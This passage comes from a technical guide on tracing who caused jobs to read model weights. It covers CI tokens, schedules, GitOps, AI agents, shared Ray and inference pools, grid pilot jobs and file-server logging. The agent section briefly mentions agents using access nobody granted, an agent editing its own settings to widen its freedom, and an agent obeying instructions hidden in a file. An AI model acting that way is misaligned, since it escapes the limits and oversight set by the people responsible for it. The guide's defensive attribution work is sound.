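If the site suspects theft, the investigator will eventually want all four, but should start by comparing the run with the previous night's. Here the trigger was the same but the code had changed, so Maya and Piotr, not Tomas, can explain the read. If the code had been the same and somebody had started the run by hand, the investigator would ask that person.

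A responder at three in the morning should call Lena, because she knows what depends on `retrain-bot` and can disable it. She is also the responsible person under the rule that a human must answer for everything a software agent does, even though she had never heard of Maya's change.

### What a build system puts in its tokens

A pipeline has to prove its identity to the cluster. The build system can store a long-lived key for `retrain-bot`, but then the cluster's log shows only that somebody had the key. GitHub and GitLab can instead issue each run a short-lived signed token that describes the run. The cluster accepts the token because it trusts the build system's signature, and there is no stored key to copy.

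GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the fields, or claims, in these tokens. For the retraining run, the most useful ones would look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "repo:lab@4417/retrain@90213:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "event_name": "schedule",
  "actor": "tomas",
  "actor_id": "58213",
  "run_id": "1184420917",
  "run_attempt": "1",
  "workflow_sha": "9f2c41e"
}
```

The subject (`sub`) identifies a repository and a branch, and the only person in the token is Tomas. GitHub has no claim for the author or the approver, but you can look up both in GitHub's records using the run number and the commit (`workflow_sha`, shortened here). Lena is in those records only if the site adds her. An organisation can define a custom property for its repositories, such as `pipeline_owner`, and have GitHub include it in every token as `repo_property_pipeline_owner`.

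The numbers in the subject prevent the kind of confusion that a reused Unix user ID causes. Without them, if the lab gave up its GitHub name and someone else registered it, the new owner's pipelines could produce the same subject. GitHub adds the numbers for repositories created after July 15, 2026, and older ones can opt in. GitLab won't issue a token whose subject contains a project path that used to belong to a different project.

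GitLab's *OpenID Connect (OIDC) Authentication Using ID Tokens* describes similar claims, including the ID number, username and email address of the "user executing the job", the commit, and the kind of event that started the pipeline. GitLab warns that people can change their username and email address, so a site should log the ID number. Another claim gives the version of the file that defines the pipeline, but it is empty if the file is in a different project, so an investigator would have to work out separately which version ran.

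None of this helps if the cluster discards it, so the administrator should have the Kubernetes API server copy the useful claims into the user's extra fields:

```json
{
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-11-07T02:03:22.518204Z",
  "verb": "create",
  "user": {
    "username": "retrain-bot",
    "extra": {
      "lab.example/event": ["schedule"],
      "lab.example/actor-id": ["58213"],
      "lab.example/run-id": ["1184420917"],
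      "lab.example/run-attempt": ["1"],
      "lab.example/commit": ["9f2c41e"]
    }
  },
  "objectRef": {"resource": "jobs", "namespace": "pipelines",
                "name": "retrain-1107"}
}
```

The pipeline's code can't alter these values because GitHub signed them, but it can pass the token on. The claims therefore show that a request came from this run or from someone who obtained a token from it.

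### Whom GitHub and GitLab name for a scheduled run

A schedule has no user, so each build system needs a rule for whose name to attach to its scheduled runs. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that someone can become the actor for a repository's scheduled runs by changing the default branch, or by editing the timing of a disabled schedule to reactivate it, as Tomas did. That person may not know what the pipeline does.

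Scheduled runs can also continue under a person's name after they leave. If Tomas leaves and the lab removes him from its GitHub organisation, the runs continue with him as the actor. If a company manages its employees' GitHub accounts centrally, scheduled runs stop once its login system has removed the actor's account, but they continue if the company only removes the actor from one organisation.

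GitLab gives each pipeline schedule an owner, initially the person who created it. According to GitLab's *Scheduled pipelines*, the pipeline runs with the owner's permissions, or with those of anyone else who starts it by hand. A schedule may become inactive if an administrator blocks its owner or the project removes them. A colleague then has to take ownership, which is inconvenient but makes someone who is still there accept responsibility. The owner still doesn't control what runs. If Maya owned the schedule and Piotr merged a change to the branch it uses, his code would run with her permissions at the next scheduled time.

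One maintainer of a GitLab project could once run scheduled pipelines with another maintainer's job token, and could edit that person's schedule without their knowledge. After this was reported on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, GitLab's *Force maintainer to take ownership of a scheduled CI pipeline* proposed that people take ownership of a schedule before they edit it. GitLab's documentation now requires this, and GitLab dealt with the token separately. Old records of scheduled GitLab runs are therefore weaker evidence about the person they name.

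The developers of Gitea, an open-source alternative, chose not to name a person for scheduled jobs. *Use action user as the trigger user of schedules* (yp05327, 2024) argued that a scheduled job runs by the clock, so its user should be a system account and "not a real user". This gives an investigator less information, but it can't lead anyone to question Tomas by mistake.

On any of these systems, an investigator should check which event triggered a run before looking at the name attached to it. If a schedule triggered the run, the name shows whose permissions or administrative change the run depended on, not who wanted it to happen. The investigator should also allow for differences between the scheduled and actual start times. GitHub warns that scheduled runs can start late when many others are waiting, especially at the start of an hour, and that it may drop some.

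### Re-runs and chains of pipelines

Anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can re-run a pipeline for up to 30 days after its first run. The re-run uses the original actor's privileges and the original commit, according to GitHub's *Re-running workflows and jobs*. Until July 2022, re-runs used the privileges of the person who requested them. GitHub changed this to make re-runs behave consistently, according to *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022).

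This can badly mislead someone who reads only the cluster's log. Suppose Maya's change turns out to be a mistake and the team removes it on Monday. On 1 December, Piotr re-runs the pipeline from 7 November. The removed code runs and reads the checkpoint again, but the token still has Tomas as the actor and a schedule as the event. The only sign of the re-run is that `run_attempt` is now 2.

The token has no claim that identifies Piotr. His name is in the `triggering_actor` field of GitHub's record of the run, which programs can request through the interface described in GitHub's *Workflow runs*. A site should therefore record both the run number and the attempt number in its audit log, and look up who started the re-run whenever the attempt number is above 1.

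On GitHub, one pipeline can also start whenever another finishes, in chains of up to three levels. The later pipeline can use passwords and write permissions that the earlier one didn't have. If a run's event is `workflow_run`, an investigator has to trace the chain back to the run that began it. An outside program can also start a pipeline by sending GitHub a message. The message can contain any data, so a field such as `requested_by: maya` is no better as evidence than a label that users write themselves.

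### Commit authors and pushes

Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the machine where someone makes the commit. It doesn't check them. Piotr can create a commit with Maya as its author by adding one option to the command:

```
git commit --author="Maya <maya@lab.example>"
```

People do this for good reasons, such as applying a patch that a colleague sent by email. But it means the author field is only a claim by whoever made the commit.

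The push is better evidence because the server has to authenticate whoever pushes. When a push starts a pipeline, GitHub shows the account that pushed as "pushed by", not the commit's author or committer. If Piotr pushes the commit he made under Maya's name, GitHub still shows that he pushed it.

Deploy keys are an important exception. A deploy key belongs to a repository instead of a person, and programs often use one to push. GitHub attributes those pushes to the administrator who verified the key when it was added to the repository. That may have been years ago, and anyone with a copy of the key could be pushing now. A site that lets deploy keys push to a branch from which jobs start loses its best evidence of who changed the code.

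Even a push from a personal account shows only who delivered the code. Piotr can push a branch that contains ten of Maya's commits, and if he merges her approved change, that delivery is also recorded under his name. A cryptographic signature on a commit shows that whoever made the commit had the signer's key. The author field can still be wrong, because Piotr can sign a commit that names Maya as its author.

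An investigator can establish which code a job ran more easily than who wrote it. Git computes a commit's hash, the long number that identifies it, from its contents and history. If the hash on the job is correct, the investigator can recover the exact code from the repository, even if every name recorded there is false. Git itself keeps no lasting record of who pushed a commit, so a site should find out how long its hosting service keeps that record and export it if necessary.

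### GitOps

In GitOps, nobody sends changes to the cluster by hand. People describe in a repository what should exist, and a controller such as Argo CD or Flux repeatedly compares that description with the cluster and applies any differences. If the lab ran its retraining this way, the repository would contain a CronJob, a Kubernetes object that creates a job on a schedule. The night would go as follows:

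1. After Piotr merges Maya's change on Friday, Argo CD updates the CronJob under its own service account.
2. At 01:50, Kubernetes' CronJob controller creates a job under another service account.
3. The job controller creates the pods under a third.
4. The pods open the checkpoint under the service account named in the job's description.

An investigator would see four accounts, none of which belongs to a person. Owner references lead from a pod to its job and then to the CronJob, but not to the commit that Argo CD applied. Argo CD keeps a history of these commits, but by default only the last ten, and a busy repository can produce that many in a day.

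The site should therefore record the commit's hash on every job. A commit can't contain its own hash, so the controller has to add it when it applies the change. It should put the hash in the CronJob's job template as well as on the CronJob itself. Each night's job then keeps a copy of the hash that was current when Kubernetes created it. If the hash is only on the CronJob, Argo CD will overwrite it at the next commit, and by Monday the record will point to the wrong code.

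A GitOps controller can start a job without any human action at the time. Suppose the repository describes a one-off job, and the cluster deletes finished jobs after an hour. If Argo CD is set to repair differences automatically, it may find the job missing and create it again, and the new job will read the checkpoint a second time. The investigator should look for the commit that was in force at 02:14, which may be months old, rather than for activity around that time.

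People with administrative access to the controller can also make it apply an older commit or a different repository. The controller's own log has to record who did this, and the site should keep that log for as long as it keeps the cluster's log.

However, GitOps makes manual changes easy to detect. If only the controllers should create jobs in a namespace, any job created there under another username is worth checking, and the audit log records that username.

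### Keeping automation accounts attributable

Each pipeline should have its own account. When several share one, the cluster's log looks like this, simplified here:

```
02:03:22  pipelines-bot  create  jobs/run-5521
02:03:40  pipelines-bot  create  jobs/run-5522
02:04:05  pipelines-bot  create  jobs/run-5523
```

One of these jobs is the retraining run, one is an evaluation and one copies finished weights to another cluster. A responder can't use the log to tell them apart, and disabling the account stops all three.

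Each account also needs an owner, who should be a named person and not a team, and an end date for that ownership. When the date arrives, the owner confirms that the account is still necessary, hands it to someone else or lets the site disable it. If nobody does this, the cluster's log looks perfectly normal. The failure appears only when the site compares its list of accounts with recent activity:

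```
account      owner    owner until  last job
export-bot   j.ortiz  2026-03-31   2026-11-07
```

The account `export-bot`, which belongs to another pipeline, was still running jobs seven months after its last owner's term ended. The problem is familiar to users of build systems. The GitLab feature request *Transfer Scheduled Pipeline Ownership to another user* reports that scheduled pipelines break when their owner's account is deactivated, and that large organisations struggle to track who owns which. It proposes a page listing every schedule and its owner, so that an administrator could transfer schedules before closing an account. A site can produce such a list itself, and should keep earlier owners on it with their dates.

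The trigger and the commit belong on the job. An ordinary stamp of the requester records the account and nothing more:

```
requester: retrain-bot
```

With the claims from the build system's token, it becomes useful:

```
requester: retrain-bot
event: schedule
run: 1184420917, attempt 1
commit: 9f2c41e
```

The site's admission policy should copy these values from the authenticated request, not from anything the pipeline's script writes.

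Finally, people shouldn't use the account themselves. If they do, the log may show something like this:

```
02:03:22  retrain-bot  10.20.9.4   create  jobs/retrain-1107  run=1184420917
02:12:40  retrain-bot  10.20.4.31  exec    retrain-1107-0-h8wqz  run=none
```

The second line records a person opening a shell in the running job. The request came from a different address and has no run number because no pipeline made it. Piotr used the same address in the earlier exec example, which is a reason to talk to him but doesn't prove that he opened the shell. If the person had used their own account, their name would be in the log.

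The best way to prevent this is to give the account no password or stored key and accept only the build system's tokens for it. Any request from `retrain-bot` without a run number should then raise an alert. Software sometimes makes this rule hard to follow. One GitLab user sensibly wanted a service account to own the team's schedules, but the button for taking ownership transfers a schedule only to the person who presses it, so the user would have had to log in as the service account.

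### When an AI agent submits the job

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out each step, for example by running commands. A pipeline runs code that somebody committed beforehand, which an investigator can read later, but an agent often writes its code as it goes. Suppose Maya asks an agent at 18:05 to find out why her training is slow, and it submits six test jobs overnight. There may be no commit and no approver, and the only trigger is a sentence she typed eight hours before the reads.

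Organisations increasingly use AI agents to automate workflows and develop software, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk on NIST's work in this area (Galluzzo, 2026). In several incidents in 2026, AI agents used access that nobody had given them. A site that can't tell an agent's jobs from a person's will struggle to investigate such an incident, or to clear the person whose name is on the jobs.

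### Agents that use the person's own account

The simplest design is to run the agent as the user. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website for scientists that works this way. Its agents write, submit and repair workflows (sets of jobs that depend on each other), and HTCondor runs the jobs. When Maya logs in with her university account, the platform starts a pod for her and creates an HTCondor token in her name. Every process in the pod, including the agent, runs under her user ID and can use her token. The agent has no account of its own and can do only what she could do herself.

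This lets a site attribute jobs using the logs it already has. Every job has a person's name on it, and neither HTCondor nor the workflow software needs changes. On HPC clusters, the same system runs under the user's Unix account and submits jobs to Slurm.

By default, the agent also has to ask the user before it submits a workflow or writes files outside the user's project folders. Without the limit on writing files, it could edit its own settings to give itself more freedom. But the agent software enforces these rules, and HTCondor would presumably accept a submission with a valid token even if the agent hadn't asked the user.

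The evidence that this works comes from case studies, mostly by the system's developers and close collaborators. The case study most relevant to attribution reconstructed the Event Horizon Telescope's images of a black hole. Two runs failed because three of the four container images were missing. The user asked the agent for help, and with the user's approval it rebuilt the container images and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs in the third run carried the user's identity, and all succeeded less than an hour after the first failure.

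In other tests, workflows of 86, 127 and 350 jobs ran to completion. The developers tried the HPC version with three test users on a three-node cluster, where a workflow ran all 12 of its jobs through Slurm. They have not yet tried it at a working computing centre. Thareja and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and note that they chose the cases themselves. The evidence shows that jobs submitted by an agent can carry the right person's name. No case tested whether an investigator could later tell the agent's jobs from the person's own.

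The scheduler's records can't show whether Maya or her agent submitted a job, because the design makes the two identical. Thareja and colleagues treat this as the aim, writing that to the audit trail, an agent's job is "a job submitted by that user". An investigator therefore needs other evidence. The platform always keeps usage figures for each user, such as how long the agent's tool calls took. It keeps the text of prompts and the commands the agent ran only if the user has opted in, and if it can't read the user's choice, it assumes they haven't. Its list of what it records about people's use of the assistant doesn't mention the approvals they give.

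So if Maya hasn't opted in and says her agent read the checkpoint by itself, the platform's records may show that the agent was busy at 02:14, but not what it did. Protecting people's prompts is reasonable on a platform for academic research, but on a cluster that holds valuable weights, the site should log every agent's commands and every user's approvals, and tell users that it does.

### Agents that have their own identity

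The alternative is to give the agent its own account and record who delegated the work to it. A token can identify both, as with the `act` claim, so the cluster's log shows that `agent-7` submitted the job on Maya's behalf. A responder can disable the agent without locking Maya out. The site can also give the agent fewer permissions than Maya has, for example access to small checkpoints but not the newest one.

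This design can hide the person who launched the job. If a scheduler records only `agent-7`, or the site loses the delegation record, the agent is just another automation account. A Slurm job has one user ID and no field for the person behind it, so the site has to store the link between the job and the person somewhere else. If a whole team shares one agent account, the site has the same problem as with the five evaluators who shared a login.

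Even a complete delegation record doesn't show what Maya wanted. She may have asked for exactly this read, or for something harmless that the agent misinterpreted. The agent may also have followed an instruction hidden in a file it opened, in which case she wrote neither the code nor the request. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs her prompt and a record of what the agent read.

Standards for identifying AI agents and attributing their actions are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The project would let systems distinguish agents from people, link each agent to specific users, and log an agent's actions under the agent's own identity. This is much closer to giving agents separate identities than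 to running them as the user. The project would also track where prompts and input data came from. The suggested test cases include automated pipelines that use agents to develop and deploy software, but the initial project would not cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

The paper asks the public for answers on the hardest points: whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorization. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo, a co-author. A later NIST post that draws on them says many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades. The page for the NCCoE project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is for "super intelligence"), summarizes the comments and was still inviting more. It doesn't yet list a practical guide.

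The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes standards such as OAuth, is working on the same problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices for applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing a new protocol. Its authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, which sells login systems. By September 2026, the IETF group that deals with software identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. That version is still a draft, so its details may change, but a site that already uses OAuth tokens for its platforms will probably not have to start again.

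Until the standards are ready, a site can keep a simple delegation record for each task:

```json
{
  "delegation": "d-20418",
  "person": "maya@lab.example",
  "agent": "agent-7",
  "task": "find out why train-7b is slow",
  "allowed": ["create jobs in research", "read small checkpoints"],
  "from": "2026-11-06T18:05:00Z",
  "until": "2026-11-07T06:00:00Z"
}
```

A service that the agent can't modify should write this record and put the record's number on every job the agent submits. The record should also give the versions of the model and any standing instructions, since both affect what the agent does. If the agent starts a second agent, the second needs its own record that refers to `d-20418`. The service should add each approval when it happens, with the time and exactly what the person agreed to.

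With such a record, if `agent-7` reads the newest checkpoint, the read looks out of place because the task allowed only small checkpoints. If the agent ran as Maya, who may read every checkpoint, the same read would look like ordinary work.

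## Attributing work in pools that run many people's jobs under one account

Starting a separate job for every piece of work can be slow, so teams often start one large job, keep it running, and let many people send it work. The cluster's records then show only the large job. Suppose Maya's lab keeps a pool of 64 nodes that an administrator started on Tuesday as Slurm job 77120, under the account `raypool` with the user ID (UID) 6100. When the nodes read the checkpoint at 02:14 on Saturday, Slurm's accounting shows job 77120 and the nodes' logs show UID 6100. Both records are correct, but Maya, Piotr and Lena all had work in the pool then, and only the pool's own software might show whose work opened the files.

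### What a shared Ray cluster records

Many machine-learning teams build such pools with Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. In *Ray tune Multi-tenancy*, a developer describes a training platform in which several users can submit jobs to one Ray cluster at the same time.

Ray's job record has no field for the submitter. *JobDetails* lists the fields it does have, including the command, the start and end times, and the node where the command runs. A metadata field accepts any text the user supplies, so a name there is no better evidence of who submitted the job than a label on a Kubernetes job.

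Ray's standard login can't show which user launched a job, because every user and node presents the same fixed token, as Ray's *Token Authentication* describes. The token keeps outsiders out, but it never expires. Ray turns this login on by default for local clusters in version 2.59 and for all clusters in version 2.61.

From version 2.55, a Ray cluster on Kubernetes can accept each person's own Kubernetes credentials instead. According to Ray, the cluster uses the Kubernetes API server to check who the person is and whether they may use the cluster. If the site logs the body of the permission check, Maya's username can appear in the API server's audit log, as with Kubeflow's notebooks. But Ray caches a valid credential for up to five minutes, so one entry may cover several jobs, and the entry doesn't identify any particular Ray job.

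A site could put a proxy in front of Ray that logs people in, forwards their jobs, and records each person's name beside the submission ID that Ray returns. This works only for jobs that go through the proxy. On a cluster with a shared token, every node has a copy, so code in a user's job could probably use it to submit another job that wouldn't be in the proxy's log. The code may not even need a second job, because jobs have full access to the cluster and everything in it, according to Ray's *FAQ*. Ray's developers recommend a separate cluster for each user, and Ray's *Security* leaves it to the site to isolate people from each other.

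### Inference services

An inference service loads a model's weights and uses them to answer many people's requests. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. A gateway checks each user's login, logs their activity in a database, and passes their requests to the cluster under a single credential belonging to the administrators. In ten months, the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users. The cluster's own records don't identify individual users, so attributing a request to one of them depends on the gateway's database.

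A read of the weights is easy to misinterpret, even with the gateway's records. If nobody has used a model recently, the next request makes the service submit a job that loads it. The model then stays loaded until it has been idle for two hours. Suppose Maya asks a question at 02:01 and the weights load at 02:14. Thirty other people then use the same copy until morning without causing another read. Tracing the read leads to Maya, although she only asked a question.

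Some reads have no requester. The Argonne service starts extra copies of a model when demand is high and restarts copies that fail. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (Trappen, Keßler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar service on the RAMSES supercomputer. In its first tests, that service started another copy once waiting times had stayed above five seconds for half a minute. The log should give the reason for such a read as "scaling" or "restart", not the name of whoever sent the last request.

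The RAMSES service also shows how easily a pool can lose records. Its database links each copy of a model to a Slurm job, a node and a network port. When a job expires or someone cancels it, a background program deletes those rows, presumably so that the gateway doesn't send requests to a server that is no longer running. An investigator on Monday might therefore be unable to tell which copy was on a node on Saturday. The service should move old rows to a history table instead.

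Large batches are easier to trace. At Argonne, each batch runs as its own job and loads the model for that batch alone, so each load corresponds to one request from one user.

Some organisations share an account on purpose. *Chat AI* (Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues, 2024) notes that several research centres send all their users' questions to OpenAI with a single key, to obscure who asked what. The Göttingen service it describes runs models on a local Slurm cluster and promises not to store users' data without consent. A service can protect people's questions and still be traceable by logging who sent each request, when, and to which model, without keeping the text.

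For attribution, what users can make the pool do matters more than how many users it has. The Argonne cluster runs only functions that administrators have registered, so an ordinary user can't tell it to copy the weights. If somebody copied them, an investigator should start with the administrators and with flaws in the server. On the shared Ray cluster, all users run their own code, so everyone with work there at 02:14 is a candidate.

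### Pilot jobs on the physics grid

Physicists argued about this problem for more than a decade. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) links computing centres that process data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Four large experiments use it: ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. Each has its own users and its own central queue of work, which it distributes with pilot jobs:

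1. The experiment submits a pilot job to a site under the experiment's account.
2. The site's scheduler starts the pilot on a node.
3. The pilot contacts the experiment's queue and fetches one user's work, called the payload.
4. When the payload finishes, the pilot may fetch another, perhaps from a different user.

When a site accepts a pilot, it doesn't know whose work the pilot will run, and that may not have been decided yet. *gLExec*, by Groep, Koeroo and Venekamp, addresses this with a small program of the same name on each node. Before running Maya's payload, the pilot gives gLExec a certificate that Maya has delegated to it. gLExec checks the certificate against the site's rules, finds or assigns a local UID for her, and starts the payload under that UID. Slurm's daemon does much the same when it starts a job, but gLExec does it when the pilot job is already running.

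Sites often assigned these UIDs temporarily from a shared set and reused them once a job had finished. Identifying Maya from a UID therefore also required the record of who had it at the time.

### The case for switching accounts

Groep and colleagues argue that without a switch of UID, a site can hardly distinguish a pilot's own processes from a user's. The pilot can log that Maya's payload has started, but one of the payload's processes can detach from the pilot and keep running. If several pilots with the same UID share the node, nobody can tell which pilot that process came from. The payload can also read the pilot's files, including the credential the pilot uses to fetch work.

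Sharing one account threatens the logs as well as the users. Gordon (2007), in *Pilot Jobs + glexec*, reports that the participants at CERN warned at a policy meeting that users could take control of the pilot software and interfere with its audit logs. If Lena's payload can rewrite the pilot's log, an entry that names Maya is poor evidence against Maya. Running each user's payload under a separate UID prevents this through ordinary Unix protections, and it lets the node's own audit log link each action to a person.

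In November 2007, WLCG's management board endorsed a policy that made the switch mandatory, subject to expert reviews and tests with the common schedulers. Participants from OSG, the US consortium, had not agreed to such a requirement. They hadn't yet consulted their sites and doubted how far they could impose it.

Gordon also reports that a draft policy on tracing included a compromise, under which anonymous access might be acceptable if users could supply only data and settings but not submit or change code. An inference service like Argonne's meets that condition during normal use, but a shared Ray cluster doesn't.

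### The case against

gLExec had to run as root in order to change accounts, so sites had to install a powerful program on every node where pilots ran. Groep and colleagues acknowledged this risk and left the decision to each site. They also acknowledged that gLExec depended on the pilot's cooperation. A dishonest pilot could skip it, or present Maya's certificate and then run Piotr's payload.

Collier, Brillault and Bockelmann based their argument in *Developing the Traceability Model to meet the Requirements* on this dependence. Sites already trusted the experiments to match each payload to the right user, and the experiments already kept detailed logs for debugging. Containers could separate users without changing UIDs, and newer versions of Linux let users create them without root. gLExec, by contrast, was complex to run, and few experiments had adopted it.

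They also warned that a payload running under a different UID could confuse the scheduler tracking the job. *gLExec Operating System Interoperability*, from Nikhef, the Dutch institute where gLExec was developed, partly answers this objection. gLExec kept the payload's processes attached to the pilot, and in a test, Torque, a common scheduler at the time, could still stop them all. The test covered only Torque, and it doesn't address the complaint that two jobs from the same user share a UID and so aren't protected from each other.

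The case for containers is stronger for isolating jobs than for proving who launched them. With gLExec, the site checked a certificate and kept its own record of it, so a pilot couldn't attribute a job to Maya unless it had a credential of hers. With containers and central logs, the site has to accept whatever name the experiment supplies. This is reasonable if the experiment's queue is well protected, but less so for a lab whose pool is run by the same people who might have copied the weights.

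### Splitting isolation from tracing

WLCG set up a Traceability and Isolation Working Group in 2016. *Traceability & Isolation WG* (Brillault, 2017) describes the group's central idea, which was that containers would isolate users and the experiments' own systems would trace them. The site would identify which experiment's job was on a node, and the experiment would identify the person who launched it.

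The group's recommendations from 2019, which WLCG's management approved, specify what each side has to be able to look up.

- **The site** starts with a time, an IP address and a particular activity, and must find the one experiment and job ID responsible.
- **The experiment** starts with a time, an IP address and that job ID, and must find the one payload and its user.
- **The experiment** must also be able to start with a user and a time, and find every pilot that ran that person's work.

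The last requirement matters after someone steals a credential, because investigators need to find everything the thief ran. The experiment must also suspend a user promptly when a site asks. If it doesn't, the site may suspend the whole experiment without penalty.

Payloads must not be able to tamper with each other's files or processes, or steal a pilot's credentials. A pilot that can't create containers may serve only one user, and before the payload starts, it must give up any credential that could fetch more work. This was hard to do. At a working group meeting, WLCG participants noted that Python needed the pilot's certificate in a file, where a malicious payload could steal it. Existing software could limit a pilot to one user, but the pilot kept a credential that could still fetch other people's payloads.

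### What the experiments did

WLCG's *pre-GDB* notes from the group's first meeting show that the four experiments began from different positions. WLCG's *Recommendations implementation update* reports their progress after 2019.

| Experiment | At the first meeting | After the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE | Kept its own logs; a payload could in theory attack the pilot and steal its credentials | Was waiting for new job software, due by summer 2021 |
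| ATLAS | Kept its own logs; didn't mix users in a pilot, but didn't separate payload from pilot | Ran payloads in containers, still with the pilot's credentials |
| CMS | Used gLExec for isolation, logging and suspension; had no independent logs | Reported that it met all the requirements |
| LHCb | Supported gLExec on the grid but didn't use it | Used containers to preserve software, not to isolate users |

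Notes from a 2019 meeting, *EOSC-hub/GN4-3/EGI/EUDAT/WLCG/IGTF/WISE/SCI Joint Security Policy Group Workshop*, record that the formal policy still required sites to map users to local accounts, although none of the four experiments, including CMS, still used gLExec.

ATLAS had also tested pilots dedicated to one user or one payload, but reversed the change because it slowed job submission. The update doesn't give figures. A dedicated pilot can't take just any payload that is next in the queue, so ATLAS presumably had to submit more pilots. ATLAS had said at the first meeting that its pilots didn't mix users, so either its practice had changed or the test went further than separating users. A lab that gives each researcher a separate Ray cluster can expect a similar problem, with machines sitting idle while someone else's work waits.

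ATLAS's containers hid the pilot's processes from the payload, but the payload still used the pilot's credentials. Storage that checked those credentials would therefore record the pilot, not the user. A replacement credential with fewer privileges was in development, with no release date.

Central logs weren't enough by themselves either, since later exercises found missing procedures and logs that the experiment hadn't kept for long enough.

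### From certificates to tokens

The grid is replacing users' certificates with tokens. A certificate normally contained the user's name, but a token may contain only an identifier that the issuer can interpret. In 2021, *Traceability and Central Suspension* raised the questions of how a security team would find the person behind such a token and whom it would have to ask.

A successor group, the Token Trust and Traceability Working Group, took up these questions in August 2023 (*Token Trust and Traceability (TTT) WG*). According to *Preliminary findings and recommendations from the Token Trust and Traceability Working Group* (2025), the need to trace work is much the same as before, but policies written for certificates have to change. The group considers isolation "solved" (Token Trust and Traceability Working Group, 2024). That may be true of the technology, but each pool still has to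 use it.

*Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment* (Doidge, 2026) reports scores for eleven threats, calculated by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. Gaps in audit logs and unauthorized work submitted through pilots each scored 6. Misuse of privileged accounts scored 12, and no threat scored higher. The scores come from discussions among grid staff, not counts of incidents. A lab that holds valuable weights should do its own scoring, because a missing log entry could matter much more there.

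The Token Trust and Traceability Working Group is still working on policy. The minutes of its August 2026 meeting record that members expected user certificates to be gone in a few years and were drafting rules on which token issuers to trust (*Token Trust & Traceability WG*, 2026).

### What a pool should record today

A pool needs three sets of records, and each has to contain values that also appear in the next.

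- **The pool's dispatcher**, the program that accepts work and assigns it to nodes, should record the authenticated person, a task ID that it never reuses, the pool's job ID, the node, the container, and the start and end times. If nobody requested the work, it should record the reason it started.
- **The node** should record which processes belonged to each container and when, and which files they opened. A service outside the pool's account should write this log. UID 6100 is still worth recording, but it can't distinguish the users.
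- **The central log** should receive both sets as they are written, on a machine that neither the pool nor its users can alter, and keep them after the pool has closed.

For the read at 02:14, the joined records might look like this, simplified:

```
dispatcher  02:13:51  start  task=t-5107  user=maya@lab.example
                             job=77120  node=n17  container=c-9e41
node n17    02:13:52  start  job=77120  container=c-9e41  process=48213
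node n17    02:14:07  open   shard-017  uid=6100  process=48213
dispatcher  02:31:22  end    task=t-5107
```

The investigator can use the process number to trace the file to the container, and then trace the container to Maya's task. If the dispatcher had recorded only that Maya used job 77120 that night, the investigator would still have three candidates.

When the dispatcher and the node belong to different organisations, as they do on the grid, the node's owner doesn't need Maya's name. WLCG's working group suggested that a pilot report each payload's start and stop to the site, with a unique code for the user that only the experiment could interpret. HTCondor's software for accepting grid jobs gained a way to log such reports in version 8.6.3, according to WLCG minutes.

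Attribution is unreliable if a task can act as the dispatcher. The credential used to fetch work must stay outside the task's container, and the task must not be able to write to the dispatcher's log. A shared Ray cluster doesn't provide that separation between jobs. A lab could keep a shared cluster for ordinary work, deny its account access to the model weights, and require anyone who needs the weights to start a separate cluster under their own name.

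Pools can still switch accounts where everyone already has a UID. *Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration* (2025) describes a multi-user mode in Globus Compute, which runs functions on remote clusters. In this mode, a privileged service starts a process for the requesting user. Switching is worth the trouble for pools that run users' own code near model weights, because the node then has its own record of whose work it ran. The dispatcher's log is still needed, since the UID alone can't show which of Maya's tasks opened the file.

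## Recording who read the model weights

The pool's joined records connected Maya's task to a model file only because node n17 had logged that the file was opened. Many clusters don't log file openings on their compute nodes, so an investigator has to look for the read in the storage system's records. Most storage systems can keep such records, but few do until an administrator turns the feature on. Even then, the records often contain a user ID (UID) that the compute node supplied without proof.

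### Which identity a file server receives

Unix machines often share files through NFS, the Network File System. With its traditional security setting, the client machine puts a UID and a list of group IDs in each request, and the server accepts them unchecked. When Maya's job opens a shard, the node's kernel puts UID 5012 in the request. Someone with root on that node can run a program under 5012 and produce an identical request. Many servers treat requests from UID 0, which is root, as coming from an unprivileged account, but root can avoid this by switching to 5012 first.

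NFS can also use Kerberos, a login system that issues people encrypted tickets. The node must then prove it holds one of Maya's tickets, and the server takes her identity from the ticket. Someone with root on a node can still steal the tickets of people whose jobs are running there, but can't pose as someone who has no ticket on that machine. A forged read under Maya's name must have used one of her tickets, so there are far fewer machines to examine.

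Kerberos is awkward for batch jobs because a ticket can expire while the job is still running. Tickets commonly last ten hours, so one that Maya obtained at 18:05 would expire at 04:05, two hours after her job started. Sites solve this with a service that stores people's tickets, renews them and delivers them to the nodes, but whoever controls that service can act as any of those people.

Kerberos makes the identity more reliable, but it doesn't create a log. The NFS server built into Linux keeps no record of who opened which file. In version 3 of NFS, clients request parts of a file without first sending an open request. Version 4 has an open request, but the server can let a client handle later opens of the same file locally. A site with a plain Linux NFS server has to log reads on the compute nodes or move the weights to storage that can log them.

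### Lustre's change log

Lustre is a file system that many supercomputers use. It spreads the contents of files over many data servers and keeps their names and permissions on separate metadata servers. According to the Lustre manual, a metadata server can write a change log of events such as creating, renaming and deleting files. The log doesn't start until an administrator registers a program to read it, and by default it doesn't record file opens or refused attempts to open a file.

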